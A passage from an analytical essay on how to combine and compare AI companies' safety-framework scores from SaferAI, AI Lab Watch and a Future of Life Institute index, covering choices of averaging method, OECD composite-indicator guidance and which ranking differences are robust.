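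The choice also affects which improvements raise a company's score most. Under SaferAI's average, xAI would gain 1.25 points by raising any dimension by five points. With a geometric mean, it would gain 2.6 points by raising treatment from 5% to 10%, but only 0.7 by raising identification from 22% to 27%.

A geometric mean works badly when any score is zero, because the whole result becomes zero. Five of the seven companies in AI Lab Watch have a zero in at least one category, so all five, including OpenAI and DeepSeek, would tie for last.

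### When can a strength make up for a weakness?

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) explains that the weights in an average determine how much of a gain on one indicator makes up for a loss on another. Because SaferAI weights its dimensions equally, a company can make up for each point it loses on treatment with one more point on governance, however poor its treatment already is. In the handbook's example, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another scores 6 on all four. Both average 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6.

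An average makes sense only if the value of improving one part doesn't depend on the others. In the handbook's example, this condition fails because several air pollutants together do much more damage to plants than the sum of their separate effects.

Harrow's safeguards against cyberattacks, its filters and its security, can partly make up for each other. Its residual risk is 0.76% a year if the filters stop 90% of criminal groups and the chance that someone steals the model is 10%. If better security halved the chance of theft, the filters would need to stop only 85% of groups to keep the risk about the same. But if the chance of theft were 25%, Harrow couldn't get below its 1% limit by improving its filters, because a thief can run the model without them. Even perfect filters would leave a risk of 4% × 0.25 = 1%.

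Strength in one stage of risk management is even less able to make up for weakness in another, because each stage depends on the others. An average is reasonable for measures that do much the same job, but it is too generous across the four stages. A geometric mean is better there, though it still lets Anthropic's 49% for governance partly offset its 21% for analysis.

If no gain on one dimension could justify a loss on another, the OECD handbook advises against both kinds of mean and suggests methods that use only the order of the companies on each dimension. The simplest is to compare two companies at a time and count the dimensions on which each leads. Anthropic and OpenAI would then tie at two each, as would xAI and NVIDIA, while Meta would beat Google DeepMind by three to one. But this method ignores the size of each lead, so Meta's one-point lead on identification counts as much as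 Google DeepMind's seven-point lead on treatment.

### Which differences are robust?

The handbook recommends recalculating a ranking with other indicators, weights and methods, and publishing the resulting range of ranks. In its example, an index of countries' technology, Finland came first under all five weighting methods, while South Korea ranged from second to sixth.

SaferAI's scores can also change when the frameworks don't. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) and *Risk Governance* (2025) are score sheets from July 2025 that use SaferAI's criteria. The table compares their scores for Meta and OpenAI with later ones from Stelling and colleagues. Neither company revised its framework during the analysis.

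| Dimension | Meta, July 2025 | Meta, later | OpenAI, July 2025 | OpenAI, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 33% | 23% | 27% | 32% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 36% | 27% | 34% | 28% |
| Governance | 15% | 15% | 38% | 35% |

Meta went from six points ahead of OpenAI on identification to nine points behind. Stricter marking alone would have lowered both companies' scores, but OpenAI's went up. Changes in these three dimensions together moved the overall gap between the two companies by almost four points.

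A lead of less than about four points in SaferAI's ranking is therefore best treated as a tie. That includes Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, Meta's over Google DeepMind, xAI's over NVIDIA, and G42's three-point lead over Meta. OpenAI's nine-point lead over G42 is too large to count as a tie, so Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have the strongest written commitments by SaferAI's criteria.

Google DeepMind's lead over Meta in the other two schemes is more robust, because it holds in every category of AI Lab Watch and every domain of the index. The combined evidence suggests that the two companies' written commitments were about equally strong in 2025, but Google DeepMind did more testing and safety research.

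Anthropic's first place in the index is also fairly secure. In December 2025 it had the best score in every domain, so no choice of weights could have put another company ahead. By July 2026 OpenAI had overtaken it in Risk Assessment, but Anthropic still led overall by 0.38.

The order of Meta and xAI depends on the date. In December 2025, xAI led by only 0.07, a gap that one or two panellists could have reversed. Seven months later, Meta led by 0.67. That gap is too large to be noise, though the index's new indicators may account for some of it. Meta had also updated its framework and answered the institute's survey in the meantime.

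Comparisons are also limited because the schemes scored companies at different times. AI Lab Watch's scores date from July 2025, a year before the latest index and a month before xAI published its August framework. The December 2025 index is a fairer match for SaferAI's 2025 scores because it uses evidence up to 8 November 2025. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so Meta's 21% and Google DeepMind's 20% may not reflect SaferAI's current view of either company.
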